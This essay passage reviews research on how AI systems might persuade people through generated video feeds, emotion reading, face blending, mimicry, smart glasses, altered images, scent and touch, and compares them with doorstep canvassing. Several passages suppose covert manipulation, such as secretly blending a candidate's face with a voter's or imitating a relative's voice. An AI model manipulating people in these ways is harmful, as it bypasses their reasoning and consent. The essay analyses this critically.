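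TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta's largest update to its ranking of short videos raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Small gains can add up, but it would take more than 60 such updates to raise sessions by 10%. These figures don't measure how AI-generated feeds affect opinions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a feed with or without generated videos and surveying them months later, as Chmel and colleagues did with human creators.

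### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Within a single conversation, a system has to judge from one person's words, voice and face whether an argument is working, because it can't wait for thousands of clicks. If the resident frowns when an avatar mentions the cost to drivers, the avatar could switch to talking about the buses.

A frown is weak evidence of what she feels. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a large review of research on facial expressions, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Suppose the resident is angry for a tenth of the conversation and scowls 30% of the time then, but only 5% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a scowl would mean anger in just 40% of cases. (The 30% comes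 from the review, and the other numbers are invented.)

Software that reads facial expressions also makes errors. In a 2020 study, Damien Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs on 937 videos of faces expressing six basic emotions. The programs named the right emotion in 48% to 62% of cases, far better than the 17% expected from guessing but worse than human observers. They were also less accurate with spontaneous expressions than with posed ones. Newer models may well be more accurate, but no program can detect anger from a face that doesn't show it.

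With enough recordings of conversations and their outcomes, a persuasive system could learn which changes in voice or expression tend to come before agreement, without identifying what the person was feeling. It can also ask the resident what worries her, and she may say that she can't afford the charge. A fair test of what the face and voice add would give two groups the same avatar, but give the system access to the camera and people's tone of voice in only one group.

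### Faces and movements that resemble the listener's

A system can also use what it receives to make itself resemble the listener. Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University and colleagues tested this with photographs in three experiments, published in 2008 as *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*. They digitally blended political candidates' faces with those of individual voters, without telling the voters.

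In one experiment, voters preferred unfamiliar candidates whose faces had been blended with their own, and did not notice the blending. A second experiment, a week before the 2004 presidential election, did the same with George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans were unaffected, but weak partisans and independents leaned towards the candidate whose face had been blended with theirs. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered much more than facial similarity, which still had some effect for unfamiliar candidates.

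An earlier experiment supports the general idea. In 2002, Lisa DeBruine found that people playing a game for money were more willing to trust a partner whose picture resembled them, but they were no less likely to betray that partner.

These results suggest that a blended face would most help an unknown candidate in a contest without party labels. Making one now takes only a photograph of the voter, and many people have posted photographs of themselves online. Albrecht and colleagues noted that avatars with a person's own face can seem uncanny, but a partial blend avoids this if nobody notices it. Using one to win votes would count as manipulation, because it gives voters no reason to prefer the candidate and seems to work only if they don't know about it.

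An animated character can also resemble a person by copying their movements. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Nick Yee had 69 people in virtual reality listen to a character argue that students should have to carry identity cards. The character copied some listeners' head movements after a four-second delay, while for the others it repeated the movements of a previous participant. The copying character was more persuasive and made a better impression, and few listeners noticed that it was copying them.

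Later experiments make this finding less secure. In 2016, Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton published two studies of virtual reality characters that copied people's head and upper-body movements during conversation. In the first, people felt slightly more rapport with the copying characters. The second, with predictions registered in advance, found no effect on rapport or trust. Neither study measured persuasion, so neither is an exact replication of *Digital Chameleons*. But if mimicry works by making people like and trust the speaker, the original effect may have been partly due to chance, as often happens with small studies.

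### Smart glasses

Smart glasses can capture what the wearer sees and hears all day, whereas a phone is in a pocket most of the time. Some glasses can display images in front of the wearer's eyes at the same time. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that this combination makes smart glasses an unusually powerful way to influence people.

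Rosenberg distinguishes glasses that only display notes over the scene from true augmented reality, in which the wearer's brain accepts virtual objects as part of the room. Those objects must behave consistently. A virtual book has to stay put when the wearer's head moves, and must not sink into the desk. The pictures can be imperfect, since a dimly lit table still seems real. In research that began in 1991, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the illusion. Rosenberg thinks Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headsets have now achieved this illusion for ordinary consumers.

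He expects two new kinds of advertising. In a virtual product placement, a sports fan might see a passer-by wearing the fan's favourite team's shirt with an advertisement for a nearby bar on it, while everyone else on the street sees a plain coat. A virtual spokesperson would be a simulated waiter or shop assistant who talks to customers and adapts to their expressions. Opponents of the road charge could use the same methods to show the resident a price tag over every car in a traffic jam.

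Rosenberg argues about what such devices could do and reports no experiment on whether they change opinions or purchases. The weaknesses of emotion recognition and mimicry would apply to glasses too. Their clearest advantage is that they can time a message to what is happening to the wearer. An assistant in the resident's ear could mention the charge just as she misses a bus, while a chatbot on her phone would have to wait for her to bring it up. Outsiders would find this influence hard to detect, because only the wearer sees and hears it.

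Rosenberg proposes that virtual products glow or otherwise look different from real ones, and that virtual spokespeople look different from human staff, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor.

### What EU law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique both materially distorts people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

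All of those conditions have to be met, so the ban probably doesn't cover a picture that gets 7% more clicks because a system learned which colours people like. A face secretly blended with a voter's own comes closer to being covered, but a regulator would still have to show that it impaired the voter's decision and that significant harm was likely. Such a rule is hard to apply to small effects on many people.

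The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are legal, but since August 2026 anyone using one has had to tell the people exposed to it. The rules cover only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as the face or voice. They don't cover a chatbot that infers from the resident's words that she is angry, even though her words may be better evidence.

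### Images altered to sway a choice

The most worrying form of this influence would be a picture or sound that made people do something without noticing and without any reason to do it. Some experiments with altered images seem at first to show this is possible.

Researchers can make an image-recognition program classify a vase as a cat by very slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that such changes can also affect people. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and had to choose between two categories. The alterations made them more likely to choose the category the researchers intended.

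People who see an image so briefly are bound to make mistakes, so Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a 2023 study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push a program towards a different category, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like one, but people chose the version altered towards the named category more often than chance would predict. This held even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a 256-level scale.

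The bias was small, and the task was well suited to detecting it. Participants had to pick one picture and had no other basis for choosing, so even a trace of cat-like texture could decide their choice. If the researchers had asked what the photograph showed, people would have said a vase. The resident deciding whether to support a road charge can consider the cost, the buses and what her neighbours think, and these would outweigh such a small effect.

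Suppose an alteration makes people choose the intended picture 55% of the time instead of 50%. Using information theory's formula for a noisy channel, the alteration conveys 1 − H(0.55), or about 0.007 bits per choice, where H is the entropy of a choice with those odds. Complete control of a choice between two equally likely options would be 1 bit, about 140 times as much. The choice would also have to matter to the person.

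A bias of that size could still be worth something to an advertiser with millions of viewers if it carried over to real decisions. The two experiments did not test this. They measured which category an image seemed to resemble, and noticing a slight resemblance to a cat is very different from wanting one. The researchers designed the alterations using computer vision models. A system trained directly on people's choices might find stronger alterations, but it would need data on a great many choices to detect such small effects.

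### Models that predict brain responses

A model of the brain could in theory make that search faster by predicting people's reactions before anyone sees the picture. Some evidence comes from a 2019 experiment in which Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a model of the visual system to design images that made particular neurons in monkeys fire more than natural images did. But these neurons respond to visual features, and the researchers did not try to change the monkeys' decisions.

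Meta's TRIBE, which won an international prediction contest in 2025, is probably the best-known model of how people's brains respond to film. It uses a film's pictures, sound and dialogue to predict activity across the brain, as measured by a scanner that tracks blood flow. On films unlike those it was trained on, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the real measurements, which corresponds to 4% to 5% of the variation. Scanner measurements contain a lot of noise that no model could predict, so TRIBE captures a larger share of the true response than that.

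The model was trained on recordings of four people who had each spent dozens of hours in a scanner, and a campaign has no such recordings of the resident. More importantly, the model only predicts where her brain would be active, so someone would still have to establish which patterns of activity lead to signing a petition. A campaign can find out which of two films gains more signatures simply by showing each one to 1,000 residents and counting.

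## Smell and touch

A phone can show the resident an AI-generated mayor and play her an imitation of her sister's voice, but it can't fill her kitchen with exhaust fumes or put a hand on her shoulder. How much this limits AI systems' influence depends on whether machines become able to produce smells and touch, and on how much smell and touch sway people.

### Why smell is hard to send

A screen can imitate most colours by mixing red, green and blue, because the human eye has three types of cone and different lights look the same if they excite all three equally. The nose has about 400 types of receptor. Each responds to many molecules, most molecules activate several receptors, and a mixture can smell very different from its ingredients. Nobody has found a small set of primary odours from which a device could mix the rest.

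Scientists don't know how many smells such a device would need to cover. In 2014, Caroline Bushdid and colleagues tested 26 people and estimated that humans can tell at least a trillion odours apart. In 2015, Markus Meister showed that their method of extrapolating from their small sample was wrong.

AI has helped with a different part of the problem, predicting what a molecule smells like. In 2023, Brian Lee, Alexander Wiltschko and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules with known smells, then had it describe 400 others. For 53% of these, its description was closer to a trained panel's average than the typical panellist's was. Wiltschko's company, Osmo, announced in 2024 that it had analysed the smell of a fresh plum and had a machine mix a copy. But this required laboratory instruments to analyse the smell and a stock of chemicals to reproduce it.

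Most people don't have a device that releases scents. An American company called DigiScents tried to sell a computer accessory with a cartridge of 128 scented oils, but closed in 2001. In 2023, researchers at City University of Hong Kong described a face mask with nine tiny generators that release scent by heating perfumed wax. It works with virtual reality, but it offers only the scents someone has loaded into it, the wax runs out, and each smell lingers after the scene has changed.

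Even under generous assumptions, such a mask has a very low bandwidth. Nine generators, each on or off, can produce 512 (2⁹) combinations, so choosing one conveys 9 bits. If the wearer could tell all 512 apart and the air cleared every three seconds, the mask would convey 3 bits per second, less than a tenth of the rate of speech. In practice, people can rarely pick out more than about four ingredients in a mixture.

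### What smells do to behaviour

A smell could still influence people without conveying much information. The best evidence for this comes from shops. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Holger Roschk and Masoumeh Hosseinpour pooled 671 measured effects of pleasant scents on customers from earlier studies. They estimated that a pleasant scent raises spending by 3% on average, and by 23% under the most favourable conditions.

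The more famous results are much larger. In 1995, Alan Hirsch reported that gamblers put 45% more money into slot machines in a scented part of a Las Vegas casino. That study compared one weekend with the weekends before and after it, so other differences between those weekends could have contributed. The 3% average is a better guide to what a shopkeeper could expect.

Even if a pleasant smell affects how much people spend, it gives them no reason to support a road charge. An unpleasant smell might affect moral judgements, because people who feel disgusted for an unrelated reason could judge others more harshly. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies that tested this idea using foul smells, bitter drinks, unpleasant films and other sources of disgust. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and it could be zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish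 positive results. Smells and tastes had larger effects than other sources of disgust, but few studies had used them.

People also pick up signals from one another's body odor. In 2017, Jasper de Groot and Monique Smeets combined 26 studies with 1,652 participants. In most of the studies, people smelled sweat collected from others who were frightened or stressed. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had smelled the sweat would show a stronger sign of fear or alertness than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 60% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that fear can spread by smell, but alarming someone doesn't persuade them of anything in particular.

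The evidence on tears is more mixed. In 2011, Shani Gelstein and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute reported that sniffing women's tears, which have no obvious smell, lowered men's sexual arousal and testosterone. Asmir Gračanin and colleagues failed to replicate the effects on arousal and attraction in three studies published in 2017. In 2023, the Weizmann group reported that tears reduced men's retaliation against a cheating opponent in a computer game by 43.7%, but only about 30 men took part. Until an independent laboratory repeats that result with a larger group, it's hard to judge whether the effect is real.

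In 2005, researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money. A later replication found no such effect, though it was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the original one.

An AI system with a scent device might make customers linger or put people slightly on edge. This influence seems small compared with what the same system can do with a paragraph of text, so it would probably lose little without the device.

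### What haptic devices can and cannot do

A screen or loudspeaker can reach people across a room, but a touch device has to press on the skin, and different parts of the skin need separate devices. Pressure, vibration, stretch, warmth and pain also rely on different nerve endings, so a device that produces one of them leaves out the rest.

Haptics, the technology that produces sensations of touch, mostly relies on vibration because small motors are cheap. *Virtual Encounters of the Haptic Kind* (2025) describes a virtual reality system that lets up to 16 people in different places touch one another's avatars, with 26 motors on each user's hands and forearms. Companies also sell vests with dozens of motors for computer games. A vest can tap someone on the chest or back, but the wearer feels vibration instead of the pressure of a person's touch.

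*A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction* (du Pasquier, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a device from Stanford that comes closer to real pressure. It uses small, air-filled fabric pouches that both sense and produce pressure. When one pouch touches an object, a paired pouch on someone's fingertip swells to match after 64 milliseconds. People generally notice a delay in touch only above 80 to 100 milliseconds, so the response feels immediate.

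In a test, 25 people compared objects with their own hands or through a robot gripper that passed the pressure on to their fingertips.

| Task | Correct by hand | Correct through the device |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the stiffness of two cubes | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Ordering three cubes by stiffness | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing two weights | 95.7% | 87.5% |
| Ordering three weights | 100% | 53.8% |

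The device conveyed stiffness almost as well as direct touch, because squeezing a soft object mainly produces pressure on the fingertips. Weight also pulls on the arm muscles, and the pouches can't imitate that pull. Participants also had to steer the robot, which du Pasquier and colleagues think made it harder to remember three sensations. Because of malfunctions, they could use only 19 people's results from a later part of the study.

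Unlike a glove, a robot can provide a body to hug. HuggieBot, a research robot developed by Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker, has a soft, heated torso. It adjusts its arms to a person's size and lets go when they do. But it stands in one place, so the resident would have to go to it for a hug.

Gloves and robots are much further from ordinary use than talking avatars. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* that remote communication still largely lacks touch. They held workshops with 24 people, including lawyers, psychologists and haptics researchers, on what could happen if this changed. Participants worried about remote harassment, and about recordings that would let someone replay a touch long after the other person had withdrawn consent. Some products for touching people remotely are already on sale, and according to *Designing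 consensual mediated social touch interactions* (2025), there are no standards to ensure consent.

The same recordings could help an impersonator. If the resident and her sister exchanged squeezes through a pair of wristbands, a system could copy the sister's squeeze as well as her voice to seem more familiar.

### Light touch and compliance

Psychologists have claimed since the 1970s that a brief touch makes people more willing to do what the toucher asks. In the best-known experiment, Crusco and Wetzel (1984) had waitresses touch some of 114 restaurant customers on the hand or shoulder while returning their change. According to Changing Minds' *touch them*, customers who weren't touched tipped 12% of the bill, those touched on the shoulder tipped 14% (40 cents more on a $20 bill), and those touched on the hand tipped 17% (a dollar more).

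Changing Minds suggests that touching the hand worked best because of the skin contact, but the difference between hand and shoulder was not statistically significant. Although touch affected what customers did, those who were touched rated the waitress, the food and the restaurant no more highly than others did.

Researchers named this the Midas touch and reported it for many other requests. In a 1980 experiment by Frank Willis and Helen Hamm, 81% of people signed a petition when the person asking touched them lightly on the arm, compared with 55% of those who weren't touched. That gap of 26 percentage points is larger than the 13 to 20 points that AI conversations added in the UK petition experiments. But signing a stranger's clipboard takes less effort than going to a website and entering an email address, and the 1980 study was tiny compared with the UK experiments.

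These field studies probably overstate the effect of touch. The person doing the touching usually knew when to do it, and someone about to touch a stranger may also smile more, stand closer or sound friendlier. Studies that found no effect were also less likely to be published. Several of the most quoted results, including one in which touch made passers-by more willing to mind a large and excited dog, came from the French psychologist Nicolas Guéguen. Nick Brown and James Heathers questioned the data in several of his papers in 2017, and a journal retracted one on high heels in 2019. His touch experiments need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

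Laboratory experiments control touch better, and they have found much less effect. The skin has slow nerve fibres that respond most to gentle stroking, and these could explain why touch makes people generous. Rosenberger, Ree and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Slow touch targeting CT-fibres does not increase prosocial behaviour*. They stroked people's arms with a soft brush at about 3 centimetres per second, the speed of a caress, and then had them divide money with someone else. Participants found the stroking more pleasant than tapping, but it made them no more generous. In the last of three experiments, people who watched a moving picture were just as generous as those who received either kind of brushing. The data favoured no difference over a difference by about ten to one.

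Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that touch doesn't increase generosity unless it has a social meaning. A waitress's touch may seem affectionate, unlike a brush on the arm in a laboratory. *Affective touch and face recognition*, a 2026 study by Bregulla, Packheiser and colleagues, came closer to a social situation. A hidden assistant stroked or held the forearms of 57 people while they imagined that the touch came from a face on a screen. The touch had no effect on how well they remembered the faces, and the results were inconclusive on whether it made the faces seem more trustworthy.

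Other claims about physical sensations have failed to replicate. A well-known study suggested that holding something warm makes people kinder, but *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* found no such effect among 861 participants across three laboratories. Another study suggested that people take a job candidate more seriously if they read the application on a heavy clipboard. *Incidental Haptic Sensations May Not Influence Social Judgments* reports a replication, with predictions registered in advance, that found evidence against this.

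If a touch affects someone through its meaning, a device can't produce the same effect just by stimulating the right nerves. The wearer would have to believe that somebody had chosen to touch them.

### Touch through a device

Devices are useful for research because they can deliver exactly the same touch every time. When a person does the touching, they know who has been touched and may treat those participants differently. *A virtual Midas touch?* (2014) addressed this problem by using a small electromechanical device instead of a hand in two experiments. In one of them, the person interacting with the participants did not know who had been touched. Together with a meta-analysis, the experiments suggested that touch from a device makes people about as helpful as human touch does.

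The earlier study *The virtual midas touch* shows how weak this evidence is. People who felt a touch through an arm strap helped more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers argued that the effect was as large as in published studies of real touch. But in small experiments, an effect can look large and still be due to chance, and the published studies may also have overestimated the effect.

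*The Meaning of the Virtual Midas Touch*, by Spapé, Hoggan and colleagues, describes a bargaining experiment that compared touch with sound, which most touch studies don't do. The 48 pairs of participants were told they would divide €0.30 at a time with a friend, a stranger or a computer, but a program made all the offers. Each offer came with a vibration in the palms, a sound or silence. People accepted slightly more offers after a vibration than after silence, but not significantly more than after a sound. Receiving any signal may therefore have mattered more than feeling one, and a phone can already provide a signal through sound.

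Spapé and colleagues did find a delayed effect that was specific to touch. After receiving a vibration, people made more generous offers to strangers in the next round. With friends, a vibration made them more generous if it had come with a good offer and less generous if it had come with a bad one. So people seem to have interpreted the same vibration differently depending on who had apparently sent it and why. Some of these results come from splitting the participants into small groups, which makes chance findings more likely.

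Vibration may be most useful to a persuader as an addition to speech. In *Persuasive Vibrations*, Saint-Aubert, Argelaguet and colleagues had people in virtual reality listen to animated speakers while a handheld device vibrated in time with the voice. The vibrations made the speech seem more persuasive, though how persuasive speech seems can differ from how much it changes anyone's mind, as the spoken conversations about feminism showed. The reasons for the effect are still unknown, according to a follow-up from November 2025. Phones and game controllers already contain vibration motors, so added vibration would be far easier to deploy than a glove.

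Devices are also poor at conveying what a touch means. *Touch Speaks, Sound Feels* (2025) cites an experiment by Jeremy Bailenson in which people tried to express seven emotions to one another through a joystick that pushed back. Their partners recognised 33% of them, compared with 14% expected by chance. In a 2006 study by Matthew Hertenstein and colleagues, strangers recognised several emotions 48% to 83% of the time when they touched each other's forearms directly. With vibration alone, people can tell apart only about five to eight pulses, so each pulse conveys at most 3 bits.

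### Touch from a robot

A robot can touch someone in the middle of a conversation, as a person would. Hoffmann and Krämer (2021), in *The persuasive power of robot touch*, tested whether this makes people more compliant. In their experiment, 48 German-speaking students discussed their studies with NAO, a plastic humanoid robot about 57 centimetres tall. An operator in another room controlled it with a fixed script. The students kept one hand on a box, supposedly so that the researchers could measure their sweating. The robot patted that hand at four points in the conversation for half of the students, and made the same movement in the air for the rest.

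During one of the pats, the robot asked whether the student would be interested in a course in business English. Leaving out six people who gave unclear answers, 17 of the 21 touched students said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 others. That is 81% against 48%. (The paper gives 63% and 37%, but those figures are each group's share of all the yes answers.)

The 33-point difference is large, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 60. The result was statistically significant by the test Hoffmann and Krämer used. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a probability of about 5.2% that chance alone would produce a gap this large, just over the usual limit of 5%. The students only had to express interest, and nobody checked whether they enrolled.

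Other outcomes hardly changed. Touched students reported feeling somewhat better, but they felt no closer to the robot and didn't rate it more highly. When the experimenter dropped some papers afterwards, 13 of the 23 touched students helped pick them up, compared with 9 of the 23 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Touched students also laughed or smiled about twice as often during the pats. They may have said yes because they were amused, and the pats would probably become less funny with repetition.

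Earlier experiments had also disagreed. Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues found that people worked longer on a boring task when a robot stroked their hand. Christian Willemse and colleagues had a robot touch people's shoulders during a frightening film, and found no effect on their heart rate, their opinion of the robot or their willingness to donate money when it asked. The donation was the outcome closest to real persuasion, and it cost participants money, unlike an interest in business English.

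### The argument from physical presence

Even if scents and pats have small effects, AI may still lack something important. A friend can embrace the resident after a funeral, share a meal with her or spend a Saturday helping her move house. These acts matter more for the time and effort they take than for the sensations they cause. The friend had only one Saturday that week and spent it helping her, which gives her a reason to think that the friend cares about her. An AI system can talk to a million people at once, so its attention is no sign that it values any one of them.

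Physical presence also makes people harder to refuse. The resident would find it more awkward to turn away a neighbour standing in the rain with a clipboard than to close a chat window. In a 2017 experiment, Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a survey, either in person or by email, using the same words. Asking in person was 34 times as effective, though some of that gap arose because people distrust links emailed by strangers.

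People who are physically present influence others partly through pressure that those others would avoid if they could. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier showed this in a 2012 study of door-to-door fundraising. When households learned from a flyer when the fundraiser would come, 9% to 25% fewer opened the door. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. An AI system that people can switch off can't apply this kind of pressure. The pressure seems to matter more for signatures and donations than for opinions.

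Sharing food may also affect how people negotiate, and an AI system can't take part in a meal. In a 2019 study by Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, pairs of strangers ate crisps and salsa and then negotiated a wage in a simulated strike. Pairs who ate from shared bowls reached agreement after 9 strike days on average, compared with 13 for those with separate bowls.

AI might still give people an experience of touch through sight and sound. In the rubber hand illusion, people who see a brush stroke a false hand while feeling one stroke their own hidden hand come to feel that the false hand is theirs. Some people in virtual reality also report feeling a touch when they only see an object touch their virtual hand. But in *Virtually simulated interpersonal touch negatively affects perceived closeness and social affiliation*, Saini, Zain and colleagues (2024) found that simulated touch can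 backfire. Students who made an avatar dance salsa with a stranger's avatar felt less close to the stranger if the avatars touched than if they danced apart. The students expected to feel nothing on their skin and felt nothing, so seeing the touch was enough to change their feelings, though not in the direction a persuader would want. Simulated touch from a familiar companion might have a different effect.

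Comfort may not require a human body either. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis* of touch and health found benefits from touch by both people and objects. Human touch improved mental health more, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers warn that small studies probably inflated the benefits overall. A chatbot connected to a warm, soft robot might therefore provide some of the comfort that critics say chatbots can't.

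Another reply is that an AI system can act through people. A campaign could use AI to choose which doors volunteers knock on, write their scripts and suggest answers through an earpiece. The volunteers would still shake hands and give up their Saturdays. This would make AI more influential, but the campaign would again need one person for every conversation, losing AI's main advantage of holding millions of conversations cheaply.

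The strongest evidence against the argument is that AI already persuades better than elite debaters and professional canvassers when both sides have to type. Most modern persuasion also reaches people through screens, and politicians win the votes of millions of people whose hands they never shake. But typing removes the advantages of being in the room, so these results don't show whether a chatbot would persuade the resident more than a neighbour on her doorstep would.

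### Canvassers at the door

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either a visit from a human canvasser or a conversation with an AI system. Field experiments on canvassing allow a rough comparison, and some also compare visits with other ways of reaching people.

In 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned almost 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive visits, telephone calls, letters or nothing before an election. A visit raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Each letter added about half a point, and the calls had no detectable effect. Later studies found that unhurried, friendly calls work better than the rushed commercial ones used in New Haven, so the quality of the conversation explains some of the difference. The results still suggest that meeting people in person helps get them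 to act.

Visits have been much less effective at changing votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on visits, letters, calls and advertisements, and concluded that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. A visitor's physical presence evidently isn't enough to overcome party loyalty.

Attitudes towards groups of people have proved easier to change. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami made voters feel about 10 points warmer towards transgender people, on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment included 501 voters, and the effect lasted at least three months. The canvassers used deep canvassing, asking voters about their own experiences of being judged.

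A larger study by Kalla and Broockman, published in 2020, found smaller effects. It covered three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In the immigration experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Adding an exchange of personal stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

These figures are in the same range as the lasting effects of AI. In the large UK study of text conversations, 3.4 to 3.9 points of the effect remained after a month, or 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30 points. In the later contests against human persuaders, 1.9 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations, remained after five to ten months. A doorstep visit with a lasting effect of 0.08 falls between these two AI results. But the canvassers spoke to American voters about immigration, while the AI systems talked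 to paid volunteers in the UK about a wide range of policies, many of which the volunteers had probably never considered.

Deep canvassing succeeded in doorstep conversations where arguments alone had failed, but in the UK study it worked less well for AI than arguing with facts. People may be more willing to tell a personal story to someone who has come to their home to hear it. The difference could also be due to the topics or the timing, since the UK study mainly measured opinions straight after the conversation, when arguments are still fresh.

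Researchers could test this directly by sending canvassers to randomly chosen homes, where they would talk to some residents themselves and hand others a tablet on which an AI system makes the same case aloud. A third group could get a link to the AI system without a visit. Comparing the first two groups would show what human conversation adds to a visit, and comparing the tablet and link groups would show how much of a canvasser's influence comes from turning up.
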